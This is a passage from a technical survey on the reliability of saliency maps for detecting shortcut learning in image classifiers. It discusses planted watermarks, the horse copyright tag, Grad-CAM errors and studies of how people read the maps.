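The masks show where the researchers put a cue, but a model may use only part of that region. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) makes a similar point about object masks. If a classifier relies on an object's surroundings, a map that correctly highlights them will score badly against a mask of the object.

SSIM adds a problem of its own. It compares small windows of two images with the formula

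SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂))

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the means of the two windows, σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances, and σ₁₂ is their covariance. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. For values between 0 and 1, c₂ is usually 0.0009.

Two faint maps can get a high SSIM score even if they have nothing in common. For two windows of unrelated noise with the same average and a standard deviation of 0.2, SSIM is 0.0009 / (0.04 + 0.04 + 0.0009), or about 0.01. If the standard deviation is 0.005, SSIM is 0.0009 / (0.000025 + 0.000025 + 0.0009), or about 0.95.

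Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, showed how misleading the measure can be. They used hand-written rules to draw an ideal set of heatmaps, which highlighted a planted stripe for spurious models and the object for normal ones, and made a second set from pure noise. The ideal maps scored 1.000 for similarity to the mask, but the noise scored 0.965. The CCM and FAM scores were about 0.99 for both sets.

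Adebayo and colleagues, by contrast, report a similarity below 0.00023 for two random images. The two groups may have scaled their maps differently, since SSIM is very sensitive to how faint a map is. In any case, the fixed thresholds for weak, moderate and high similarity are hard to defend. The large gap between the tag and blur scores is better evidence than any single score, although the masks' different shapes also affect that gap.

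### Information that a person can't see

Cardozo and colleagues proposed testing whether a second classifier could tell from a saliency map if a model relied on a planted cue. For each cue, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models. They trained the second classifier on maps from 70 models of each kind and tested it on maps from the other 60. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score. A score of 50% would mean that the maps gave the classifier no useful information.

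The cues were a square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and faint noise over the whole image. The images came from two datasets of simple computer-drawn shapes, and integrated gradients produced the saliency maps.

| Picture collection | Square | Stripe | Noise over the whole picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 79.9% | 83.1% | 71.7% |
| 3dshapes | 100% | 99.6% | 98.7% |

On 3dshapes, the classifier succeeded even with pictures that did not contain the cue and belonged to another class. People could see nothing unusual in the maps for those pictures. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that maps contain a lot of information about spurious cues, but often in a form that people can't perceive. This fits the earlier finding that the maps fail in practice, including in Adebayo and colleagues' 200-person study.

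The result doesn't give developers a way to find an unknown cue. The second classifier learned from 140 models, and the researchers already knew each model's reliance on that cue. A developer with a single suspicious model has no such collection and would need to know the cue to create one.

It is also weak evidence about blur. Noise covers the whole picture, but it adds variation between neighbouring pixels, whereas blur removes it. On dSprites, noise was also the hardest of the three cues to detect from a saliency map.

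### Forcing the model to use the cue

A high spurious score shows that a cue can change a model's answer, but not that the model ignores everything else. Adebayo and colleagues' hand model may use both the tag and the bones, and if it does, a correct map would highlight both. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, had already designed an experiment that avoids this problem.

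The researchers collected bird photographs from Flickr, took pairs of similar species, and randomly reassigned the labels. Nothing about the birds could then predict the label, so a model that used only the birds would be right half the time. Next, they altered part of every image in one of the two new classes by blurring it, changing its brightness or hue, adding noise, or adding a watermark. A model with high accuracy therefore had to be using the alteration.

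They trained 100 ResNet-34 models in this way, and 70% of them were more than 95% accurate. For these models, they calculated the share of each map's total that fell in the region where the cue could appear:

share = sum of |attribution| in the region / sum of |attribution| in the whole image

This avoids SSIM and does not penalise a speckled map. The models had nothing else to use, so the share should be close to 100% whatever the size of the region.

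The five methods were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. LIME and SHAP hide different combinations of image segments and record how the output changes. LIME fits a linear model to the results, and SHAP uses them to estimate Shapley values.

None of the methods consistently came close to 100%. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image on average. A random map would put 40% there, so SHAP got only about halfway from chance to 100%. Its results also depended strongly on the type of cue.

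Zhou and colleagues then tracked the maps during training. As a model's accuracy rises, it must be relying more on the cue, so the share should rise too. Only SHAP with watermarks showed this clearly. When the researchers varied how visible the cues were, SHAP with watermarks was again the only combination with a consistent trend, and it did worse on less visible marks, which a developer is most likely to overlook without a map.

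The maps were also often better at showing a watermark's presence than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network detects the mark and predicts the other class by default when there is none. LIME can easily hide a mark but can't add one to an image that lacks it. Blur is similarly difficult because hiding part of a blurred background doesn't restore the missing detail.

This is the best evidence that the problem is not just an effect of SSIM or of models that use several cues at once, although it covers only artificial blur and one type of network. Before analysing a real model, Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run", which means training a model that must use a known cue and checking whether the chosen method highlights it.

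### Compact cues and edges

Saliency maps can locate some planted cues. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a model that learned to label any picture with a white square in the corner "automobile". On pictures with the square, the map's strongest point was in the right place 96% of the time for the gradient and 100% for Grad-CAM. On pictures without the square, the figures were 56% and 92%. This was an easy test, because the square always appeared in the same corner and only the map's strongest point had to be right.

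Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) ran a harder test in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They trained a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19 to misclassify any picture that contained a certain patch. For example, the ResNet classified pictures with a smiley face anywhere in them as "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. They then computed maps for 100 pictures with 16 attribution tools and measured how well each map correlated with the patch's true position.

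The baseline for comparison was an edge detector, which marks outlines in a photograph without using the network. Only occlusion consistently beat it. The plain gradient, LIME and three other methods were only modestly better than the edge detector on average. The patches were easy for people to see and covered about 8% of the picture, so this is a poor result even for compact cues.

A saliency map that partly follows the edges in a photograph will be brighter on a sharp beetle than on a blurred hedge in the background, whichever one the classifier uses. *Feature salience* (2026) raises a similar concern about watermarks, which may appear on a map because they stand out visually.

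Casper and colleagues also trained the ResNet to respond to changes in the style of a whole picture, such as a texture of jellybeans or wood grain. These cues worked 82% to 100% of the time, but the researchers tested the 16 tools only on patches. A change to the whole picture has no outline to compare with a saliency map, so tests that rely on this comparison leave out the cues that most resemble blur.

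### Cues spread across the picture

Recent work on detecting AI-generated photographs is closer to the blur problem, because the evidence is often a statistical trace across the whole picture. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) studied photographs attached to online product reviews. They tested each saliency map by deleting the regions it ranked highest and measuring how far the detector's score moved, rather than by comparing the map with a mask. A map passed only if the score moved reliably more than it did for a random map.

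One of their detectors classified 96 out of 100 edited photographs as real, and no map of it beat a random one. Of the 17 maps they tested on a better detector, twelve passed on photographs edited in one place with AI, but only eight passed on fully generated ones. Methods that alter the image and measure the effect did best. None of the Grad-CAM variants showed an advantage on either kind of picture, which weakens the case that Grad-CAM handles diffuse cues better than pixel gradients do.

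The deletion test may favour methods that themselves work by deletion. A detector of generated images also isn't an object classifier. Kuturin and colleagues stress that beating a random map doesn't make an explanation faithful. Still, their results show that a method's success depends on the model as well as the cue.

In the same project, the researchers found a diffuse shortcut without using a saliency map. The real photographs were WebP files and the generated ones were JPEGs. A detector trained on them scored 0.9999 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy. When the researchers converted the generated test images to WebP, its score fell to 0.7254, so it had mostly been detecting the file format.

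Diffuse cues can also overlap. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that cues such as background texture and a colour cast are hard to separate in a heatmap because they occupy the same pixels. Maps of deeper layers can help, since different channels may respond to the two cues, but people can't read those maps as pictures. Pooling maps across a dataset doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) divides images into blocks and compares how models rank them, which suits a cue with a regular position better than a blur that surrounds objects of every shape.

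### Changing the picture and watching the map

A saliency map that measures reliance on the background should change when that reliance changes. In *Lost in Context*, Adhikari, Kumar and colleagues (2024) altered the backgrounds of ImageNet photographs, either replacing them with backgrounds from other photographs or adding fog, snow, noise, pixelation or motion blur to the original scenery. They made maps with Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and three other methods, and calculated the share of each map that fell outside the object.

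Motion blur in the background lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 95.9% to 93.6%, while a background from another class lowered it to 82.1%. Yet among correctly classified images, the background's share of the saliency map hardly varied across the kinds of swapped background. It stayed above 30% even when the background was solid black or pure noise.

A constant share isn't necessarily wrong, because a classifier may rely on a misleading background as much as a helpful one. The results for object size are harder to reconcile with accurate maps. Adhikari and colleagues found similar shares for objects that filled 30% to 50% of the picture and objects that filled less than 20%. But in Fatima and colleagues' experiments, a random background reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy far more when the object was smaller. The maps apparently didn't reflect this greater dependence on the background, though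 the two groups used different pictures and tests.

The maps did reflect one difference between models. With one method, the background's share was above 60% for a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet-9 and below 40% for one trained on all of ImageNet. This agrees with the larger background gap of networks trained on the smaller dataset. A map may therefore help compare two models even when it can't show how much either depends on the background of a particular photograph.

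Blurring the whole photograph causes a different problem by distorting the saliency map. *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim, 2022) reports that Grad-CAM maps moved further from the map of the sharp original as blur increased. In one example, the map for "fish" highlighted the man in the picture instead of the fish. Further training on blurred images improved the network's accuracy, but its maps remained distorted.

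They then trained a network to recognise blurred images and to produce the same Grad-CAM maps that an ordinary network gave for the sharp originals. This improved the network's accuracy and made its maps more similar to those for the sharp originals. Thirty-two people rated how well each map represented the label of a blurred photograph. The distorted maps averaged 3.1 to 5.0 out of 10, depending on the amount of blur, and the corrected maps averaged 6.0 to 7.2.

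Zhang and colleagues treat the map of the sharp photograph as the correct one. But a network may use different evidence when the fish is too blurred to recognise, so a map that highlights the man could be accurate. Training that moves the highlight back to the fish makes the map more convincing to people, but if the network had learned to use the blur itself as a cue, it could also make that dependence harder to notice.

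## Why saliency maps highlight regions the model does not rely on

The best-known success of saliency maps was revealing that a classifier recognised horses by a photographer's copyright tag. Later experiments suggest that the map alone would have been weak evidence of this, because maps often highlight such marks whether or not the model has learned to use them.

### The tag on the horse pictures

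*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network pretrained on ImageNet. The other used an older technique that summarises small patches of a picture as a long list of numbers, called a Fisher vector, and passes it to a linear classifier. The two were about equally good at recognising horses, with average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

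In saliency maps computed with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the network's map highlighted the horse and rider. The Fisher vector classifier's map instead concentrated on the lower left corner, which contained a small copyright tag. The researchers found similar tags on about a fifth of the benchmark's horse pictures, and no one had noticed them for almost a decade.

They then removed the tag from the pictures. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, and the highlight in the corner disappeared while the rest of the map stayed the same. The network's answer and map barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier's answer changed to "horse". This classifier also recognised boats largely by the water below them, and it labelled a shipwreck on dry land "aeroplane".

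The edits prove that the classifier relied on the tag. The researchers used the map to decide where to look, but it can't show how often a map would highlight a tag that the model doesn't use. Measuring that requires comparing models that use the same tag in different ways.

### The same test with cats and dogs

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues made this comparison in *Feature salience* (2026), using 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They created three versions of the collection. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, a logo with some text, near the top of the picture. In the balanced version, half of each had it, so the watermark carried no information about the label. The third version had no watermarks.

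They trained 25 convolutional networks on each version and tested each network on all three versions. The table shows the average AUROC, the chance that a model gives a random dog picture a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture. Guessing would score 50%.

| Training pictures | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3% | 79.0% | 86.3% |
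| Balanced | 88.7% | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| No watermarks | 84.7% | 87.1% | 89.8% |

Only the models trained on confounded images relied on the watermark. They did best when the watermark predicted the label and scored 13 points lower when it didn't. The models trained on balanced images did about equally well on all three test sets.

Clark and colleagues then computed saliency maps for every test picture, both with and without the watermark. They used integrated gradients and two versions of LRP, along with Deconvolution, a forerunner of guided backpropagation, and Gradient SHAP, a relative of integrated gradients that samples several reference images. For each map, they calculated

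relative importance = average |attribution| in the watermark's area / average |attribution| in the whole picture

Relative importance was about 1 when the picture had no watermark and about 2 when it had one. This was true of all three kinds of model, including those that had never seen a watermark in training. The next table shows how much of the variation in relative importance each factor explained.

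| Method | Watermark in the picture | Training version, all three | Training version, confounded or balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 31% | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 64% | 11% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 10% | 2% |
| LRP-ε | 67% | 8% | 3% |
| LRP-αβ | 54% | 15% | 3% |

The last column matters most to someone looking for shortcuts, because it compares models that used the watermark with models that had learned it was uninformative. The difference was in the right direction for every method, but far too small to recognise in a single map.

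Training explained more of the variation when the comparison included the models trained without watermarks, but this was misleading because the watermark was more prominent in their maps than in those of the models that had learned to use it as a shortcut. A developer ranking the three kinds of model by how brightly the watermark showed up would have placed the shortcut models below models that had never encountered it.

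### Edges and bright pixels

Clark and colleagues also ran the pictures through a Laplace filter, a simple edge detector. Its output resembled the saliency maps and highlighted the watermark too. The watermark's presence explained 39% of the variation in relative importance for the filter, and 51% when they used each pixel's brightness as its importance.

To separate the effects of edges and brightness, they repeated the experiment with inverted colour values, so that 1 stood for dark and 0 for bright. Edges are just as strong under this encoding, and the models were about as accurate as before. But in maps from Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the watermark now received less relative importance than the same area without it. Integrated gradients also showed this for the confounded and balanced models. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark extra importance, which suggests that these two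 methods respond more to edges.

Gradient times input can highlight different pixels depending on how the image is encoded. Suppose a two-pixel classifier's score is 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, where x₁ = 0.9 is a bright watermark pixel and x₂ = 0.1 is a dark pixel beside it. Gradient times input gives 0.45 and 0.05, so the watermark dominates the map. If the pixel values are inverted, they become 0.1 and 0.9, and the same classifier becomes 1 − 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂. The score is still 0.5, but gradient times input now gives −0.05 and −0.45, so the dark pixel dominates. The classifier gives both pixels equal weight in either case. Integrated gradients behave the same way here if the reference image is all zeros, because zero means black under one encoding and white under the other.

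A second experiment used lightness, a cue that covers the whole picture. Clark and colleagues took 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles and separated each into hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded version, they darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. Models trained on these had an AUROC of 96.8% on similar pictures but only 64.3% when lightness no longer predicted the label, so they had relied heavily on lightness.

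For these models, lightness was as useful a cue in dark pictures as in bright ones, because darkness indicated an animal and brightness indicated a vehicle. But four of the five methods assigned more importance to the lightness channel in brightened pictures and less in darkened ones, whichever version the model was trained on. Only Deconvolution came close to tracking the shortcut. It gave lightness slightly more importance in both darkened and brightened pictures for models trained on the confounded version, and showed no noticeable difference for the other models.

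### What this means for the horse tag

The horse finding still holds, because Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag and pasted it elsewhere, and the Fisher vector classifier's answers changed. But the cat and dog experiment undermines the more general claim that a highlighted mark reveals a shortcut. Checking whether the mark is more common in one class doesn't show that the model relies on it either. That check would have found the tags on the horse pictures, even though the neural network hardly used them.

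That network also suggests that maps show more than what stands out in a picture. On the same photograph, LRP highlighted the tag for the classifier that used it but not for the network that didn't. However, this was a single small tag, and the two models were so different that LRP needed different rules for each. Clark and colleagues used the LRP settings from the horse study but tested only one type of convolutional network and no Fisher vector classifiers.

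Their result does not prove that saliency maps are independent of the model, for two further reasons. First, they took absolute values before measuring importance, which discards whether the watermark counted for or against "dog". A model that had learned the shortcut might differ from the others mainly in that sign. Second, watermarks also affected the models trained without them, whose AUROC fell from 89.8% to 87.1% when half of the test pictures had a watermark. Some of the highlighting in those models' maps may therefore have been correct. This second objection applies less to the comparison between confounded and balanced models, because the watermark hardly affected the balanced models' accuracy.

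Clark and colleagues argue that many apparent successes of saliency maps need to be re-examined. Brain lesions often stand out from the surrounding tissue in a scan, so a saliency method that favours conspicuous structures would highlight them even if the model relied on something else. Benchmarks that insert artificial lesions into scans could overrate methods for the same reason.

### Maps that hardly change when the weights are random

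If a saliency map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing the weights of trained networks, including an Inception v3 trained on ImageNet, with random numbers. They started with the layer nearest the output and worked back towards the input, comparing the maps with the originals at each step.

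Randomizing the model's weights substantially changed the maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM. Maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, hardly changed, even when every weight was random. Both kinds of map looked much like the output of an edge detector, so guided backpropagation may have matched the hospital tag best in the planted-cue experiments just because it traced the tag's outline.

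After Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights in several blocks of layers, the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed a bird's outline, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. But when the researchers kept the signs, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. The information about the network was mostly in the signs, which many published maps leave out.

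A second test used networks trained on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of those labels. Such a network has learned nothing general about what a handwritten 0 looks like, yet maps of a 0 from integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed the digit clearly. One reason is that both methods give the black background a score of zero whatever the gradients are, so the digit's shape appears in any network's map.

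Whether a saliency method passes the randomisation test depends partly on how one measures similarity between maps. Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM among the methods that pass, but by the structural similarity index (SSIM), its maps for the randomised Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those from guided backpropagation.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of the weight test also depend on the data and the task. When a photograph contains one prominent object, a map that traces edges can look like a map that correctly shows the evidence. The researchers therefore made images with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one model to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and both passed the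 modified test.

Guided backpropagation can reflect which of two objects a model uses, so it is more than an edge detector. But identifying the relevant object in a purpose-built image is much easier than showing whether a classifier that mostly uses a dog also uses a watermark beside it. The 2018 tests are best at ruling methods out. If a method produces the same map for a picture when the model's weights are random, it can't explain how the trained weights handle that picture, but a map that does change may still be wrong.

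### Regions that cancel noise

A model can also rely on a region that carries no information about the label, by using it to remove noise from an informative feature. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor.

Suppose a classifier has to tell light-coloured dogs from darker cats using two measurements, the brightness of the animal's fur and the brightness of the wall behind it. Without lamplight, the fur measures 0.6 for a dog and 0.4 for a cat. Lamplight adds 0.3 to both the fur and wall measurements.

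| Picture | Fur | Wall | Fur − wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, lamp on | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Dog, lamp off | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Cat, lamp on | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Cat, lamp off | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

The wall is equally bright for dogs and cats, so it doesn't predict the label. Fur brightness alone can't separate the animals either, because a cat with the lamp on is brighter than a dog with the lamp off. A classifier that subtracts the wall's brightness from the fur's separates them perfectly. Its gradient is 1 for the fur and −1 for the wall, so a saliency map of absolute values highlights both equally.

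The model does rely on the wall, and painting it a different colour would change the score, so this isn't strictly a false alarm. But it would be wrong to conclude that the model had learned a shortcut, because if it were forced to ignore the wall, it would start to confuse brightly lit cats with dimly lit dogs.

Altering the wall can't by itself show whether the wall is a spurious cue, because the score would change either way. A developer would also need to check whether the region predicts the label on its own. Wall brightness doesn't in this example, but the watermark in the confounded cat and dog pictures does.

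Clark and colleagues suspected that their balanced models might use the watermark in this way, subtracting it from the parts of the animal it covered. If that explained the highlighting, the balanced models' maps should have assigned the watermark more importance than the maps of models trained without watermarks. The balanced models' maps assigned it less, so suppression can't be the main explanation there. It could still matter in other datasets. Clark and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which popular attribution methods consistently assigned importance to suppressors.

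### Grad-CAM's averaged gradients

Grad-CAM can highlight the wrong place because it gives each channel a single weight, averaged over the whole picture. The network may use a pattern as evidence for the class in one place and against it in another, but Grad-CAM gives the pattern the same weight in both.

Suppose a channel has two cells, both with activity 3. The gradient of the class score is 3 for the first cell and −1 for the second. If the rest of the network is linear, the cells contribute 3 × 3 = 9 and 3 × −1 = −3 to the score. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to (3 − 1) / 2 = 1 and multiplies each cell's activity by that average, which gives a map of (3, 3). The map shows both cells supporting the class equally, although setting the second cell to zero would raise the score by 3.

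Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed leaving out the averaging step. HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient and then adds up the channels:

H(i, j) = Σₖ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j) × Aₖ(i, j)

This gives 9 and −3 in the example, and software usually sets the negative value to zero. Draelos and Carin prove that if a network has a single fully connected layer after its last convolutional layer, the HiResCAM values before negatives are set to zero are exactly the terms the network adds up to get the score, apart from a constant. Grad-CAM has no such guarantee. In their tests on photographs, Grad-CAM's highlights were often larger and rounder than HiResCAM's, which could make a model seem to use more of the object or its surroundings than it does.

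The error disappears in a common design, used by ResNet-50, that averages each channel over the whole image before a single final layer. Every cell in a channel then has the same gradient, so averaging the gradients changes nothing, and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same map at the last convolutional layer. The error affects networks such as VGG, which have several fully connected layers after the convolutions, but it can't explain misleading Grad-CAM maps of a standard ResNet-50.

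### Highlights on pixels the network cannot see

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, showed how far this error can go by building networks that cannot use part of the picture. They first analysed a small network with one convolutional layer, a pooling layer and one linear layer. They set all the linear layer's weights for the lower half of the picture to zero and gave the other weights random values. They then proved that the average Grad-CAM value at cell (i, j) over such random networks is at least

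(V − 20)/√V × √(h′w′/16π) × τ²/(hw) × ‖m‖

V is the number of channels, which must be more than 20, and τ is the standard deviation of the random weights. Each channel has h × w cells before pooling and h′ × w′ after it. The last term, ‖m‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values in the image patch that feeds the cell. It is above zero unless the patch is completely black.

Grad-CAM calculates each channel's weight from gradients in the upper half, the only half the network can use, and then applies that weight to the whole channel. Anything that activates the channel in the lower half can therefore also appear on the saliency map.

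The result is an average over random networks, so individual maps may not highlight the hidden half. The random weights are symmetric around zero, so the weighted sum of the channels at any given cell is equally likely to be positive or negative. Grad-CAM sets the negative sums to zero, which makes the average positive. A given hidden cell would stay blank in about half of the random networks.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested whether the problem persists after training by modifying a VGG16 so that its fully connected layers received nothing from the lower 9 of the 14 rows in the last convolutional layer. Because convolutions mix neighbouring pixels, the network could still use some of the image area under those rows, but the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows could not affect its output. The network classified 66.5% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the unrestricted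 version.

They tested it on 100 collages and 100 generated pictures, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the hidden part. For each map, they took the square root of the sum of squared values in the hidden part and divided it by the same quantity for the whole map. On the collages, this ratio averaged 23% for Grad-CAM, between 20% and 52% for six related methods, and zero for HiResCAM.

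Any value above zero is an error, because changing the hidden pixels can't change the network's output. But the percentages look worse than they are. A map with the same value everywhere would score 49%, so Grad-CAM did favour the visible part. The test pictures were also chosen to provoke the error, since each had an animal in the hidden area to activate the channels.

HiResCAM avoided these false alarms but missed regions that the network could use. Its maps were blank over the bottom 61% of the picture, although only the bottom 24% could not affect the network's output. A cell near the edge of the blank area responds to pixels well below the square it covers on the map, so those pixels could affect the output even though the map showed nothing there.

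### Regions whose effect depends on the rest of the picture

A region's Shapley value averages the region's effect over many versions of the picture, so it can differ from the effect in the complete picture and can even have the opposite sign.

Suppose a fish classifier gives a score of 0 to a blank image, 2 to the water alone, 5 to the fish alone and 4 to the fish in the water. Adding water to the blank image raises the score by 2, but adding it to the fish lowers the score by 1. The Shapley value of the water is the average of these two changes, 0.5, so the map shows water as evidence for "fish", even though removing the water from the photograph would raise the score from 4 to 5.

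*Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) compares Shapley values with the least core, another rule from game theory, which divides the score so that no group of regions gets much less than it would earn alone. The two rules give the same answer with only two regions, as in the fish example, but can differ with more. Some regions of Salient ImageNet pictures had an effect on the prediction that changed sign with context. Shapley values gave these regions more credit than the least core did in 82.5% of cases for a ResNet-50 and 80.6% for a transformer. In randomly chosen regions, the least core gave more credit on average.

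This suggests that Shapley values tend to overstate the role of distracting backgrounds. It doesn't establish that the least core gives the right amount, because both methods divide a total and neither measures what happens when someone changes the background.

### "Elsewhere" concepts

A transformer's attention layers pass information between patches, so the model can store information about an object in the patches around it. Fel and colleagues found "Elsewhere" concepts in DINOv2 that are active everywhere except on the object, but only if the object is present. A rabbit concept like this would be active on the grass, fence and sky around a rabbit, but not on the same scenery without one.

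Suppose a picture of a rabbit on grass has ten patches. The rabbit covers two of them, and an "Elsewhere" concept has an activity of 1 on the other eight. If each active patch adds 0.5 to the score for "rabbit", the concept contributes 4 points. Removing the rabbit would stop the concept firing and eliminate all 4 points, while replacing the grass with sand would leave the score the same because the concept would still fire on the sand. But a map of where the points arise in the last layer would highlight all the grass and leave the rabbit blank, so a developer could easily conclude, wrongly, that the classifier recognised rabbits by grass.

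Such a map correctly shows which patches hold the information in the last layer, but that information came from a different part of the photograph. The risk of this error is greatest for methods that work on a transformer's internal patches, as Grad-CAM would. In this example, occlusion would highlight the rabbit because it changes the pixels and reruns the whole network.

### Whether importance on the background is a fault

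Developers often take a high share of importance on the background, rather than the object, as a sign that a classifier is faulty. Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, using computer-generated images of 82 kinds of German traffic sign.

The researchers rendered three datasets in which each road sign appeared in its usual surroundings, such as wildlife warnings in the countryside and warnings about children in towns. In three other datasets, the surroundings were random. Within each group, the datasets differed in how much the camera angle varied. Each dataset had 500 training pictures and 600 test pictures per sign. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 and two sizes of ConvNeXt on each dataset and computed saliency maps with Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP. Because they had generated the pictures,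 they knew exactly which pixels belonged to the sign.

The table shows the share of positive importance that Kernel SHAP placed on the sign, for models trained on pictures taken from straight ahead.

| Training backgrounds | ConvNeXt-Small | ConvNeXt-Tiny | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual surroundings | 63.3% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Random surroundings | 65.9% | 63.7% | 74.2% |

As expected, the maps usually placed more importance on the background when it predicted the sign, but the shift was only one to three percentage points. Even when the background was random and carried no information about the label, 26% to 36% of the importance fell outside the sign. Grad-CAM was less consistent. For ConvNeXt-Small and pictures taken from straight ahead, it placed more importance on the sign for the model trained with informative backgrounds than for the one trained with random backgrounds.

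The background share may be high because a classifier needs the background to see a sign's outline. A triangular sign can't be a speed limit, so recognising the triangle rules out many answers. To test this, Sielemann and colleagues trained further models on signs of only one shape, where the outline no longer helped tell the classes apart. For ConvNeXt-Small, the share of importance on the sign rose by 4.2 points for circular signs, 7.4 for triangular ones and 3.0 for rectangular ones. With the same moderate variation in camera angle, switching from usual to random surroundings had raised that share by only 2.1 points.

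This supports the outline explanation but isn't conclusive. The single-shape models sorted signs into 25 classes instead of 82, so their task differed in more than the outline. Kernel SHAP also hid squares of 32 × 32 pixels, many of which would have covered both the edge of a sign and some of the scenery. With smaller squares, the share on the sign fell further, though the order of the three shapes stayed the same.

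Sielemann and colleagues also argue that attention to the background can be useful. On test pictures with the usual surroundings, models trained on such pictures were consistently more accurate than models trained with random surroundings, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the difference was tiny (99.89% compared with 99.88% for ConvNeXt-Small on pictures taken from straight ahead), so the experiment is weak evidence about tasks in which the background is more informative.

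The share of importance outside the sign can be a poor predictor of how much accuracy a model loses when the background changes. For the ConvNeXt-Small trained on signs in their usual surroundings, more than a third of the positive importance was outside the sign, yet its accuracy fell only from 99.89% to 99.80% on signs in random surroundings.

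## What people learn from saliency maps in practice

A developer may judge a model correctly from a poor saliency map or misread a good one, so several research groups have tested the people who read the maps. They showed participants a classifier's answers, with or without explanations, and asked whether they would trust the classifier or what they expected it to do next.

### Wolves and snow

The best-known success comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), whose *Why Should I Trust You?* introduced LIME. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier was linear and used features from an early layer of an Inception network. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

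The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one machine learning course. Eight were correct. In the other two, the classifier labelled a wolf without snow "husky" and a husky on snow "wolf". The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with LIME explanations and answered again.

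| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

That is a large change, but the conditions made the flaw easy to spot. Twelve students had already noticed the snow from the two mistakes, and a developer who samples pictures at random may not see any such mistakes. If 2% of the pictures break the pattern, a random sample of ten will include at least one of them only 18% of the time. No group answered twice without explanations, so some students may have changed their minds just from thinking about it again. Everyone also judged the same faulty classifier, so we can't tell whether the explanations would have lowered their trust in a sound one too.

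*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes another wolf and husky study with a better control group, which saw highlights that depended on the picture but not on the classifier. People who saw maps from real attribution methods, including SmoothGrad and occlusion, predicted the classifier's answers better than this group did. So the maps helped by giving people information about the model, at least when the cue was as obvious as snow.

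Ribeiro and colleagues also asked people to choose between two text classifiers that sorted online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. One scored 94.0% on test posts but only 57.3% on websites from elsewhere, because it relied on things like author names. The other, trained without many of these words, scored 88.6% on the test posts and 69.0% on the websites. Anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the worse model. Crowd workers with no machine learning expertise were good at picking the better one after seeing explanations of both.

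Text may be a much easier case than photographs, because a highlighted author name identifies the cue by itself.

### The 200-person study

Adebayo and colleagues, who planted the tags, stripes and blurs, also tested whether people could detect a model's reliance on such cues. They asked 200 people to assess a dog breed classifier. The group included 30 machine learning researchers, 21 practitioners, 50 others who knew the field well, and 52 people with no familiarity with it.

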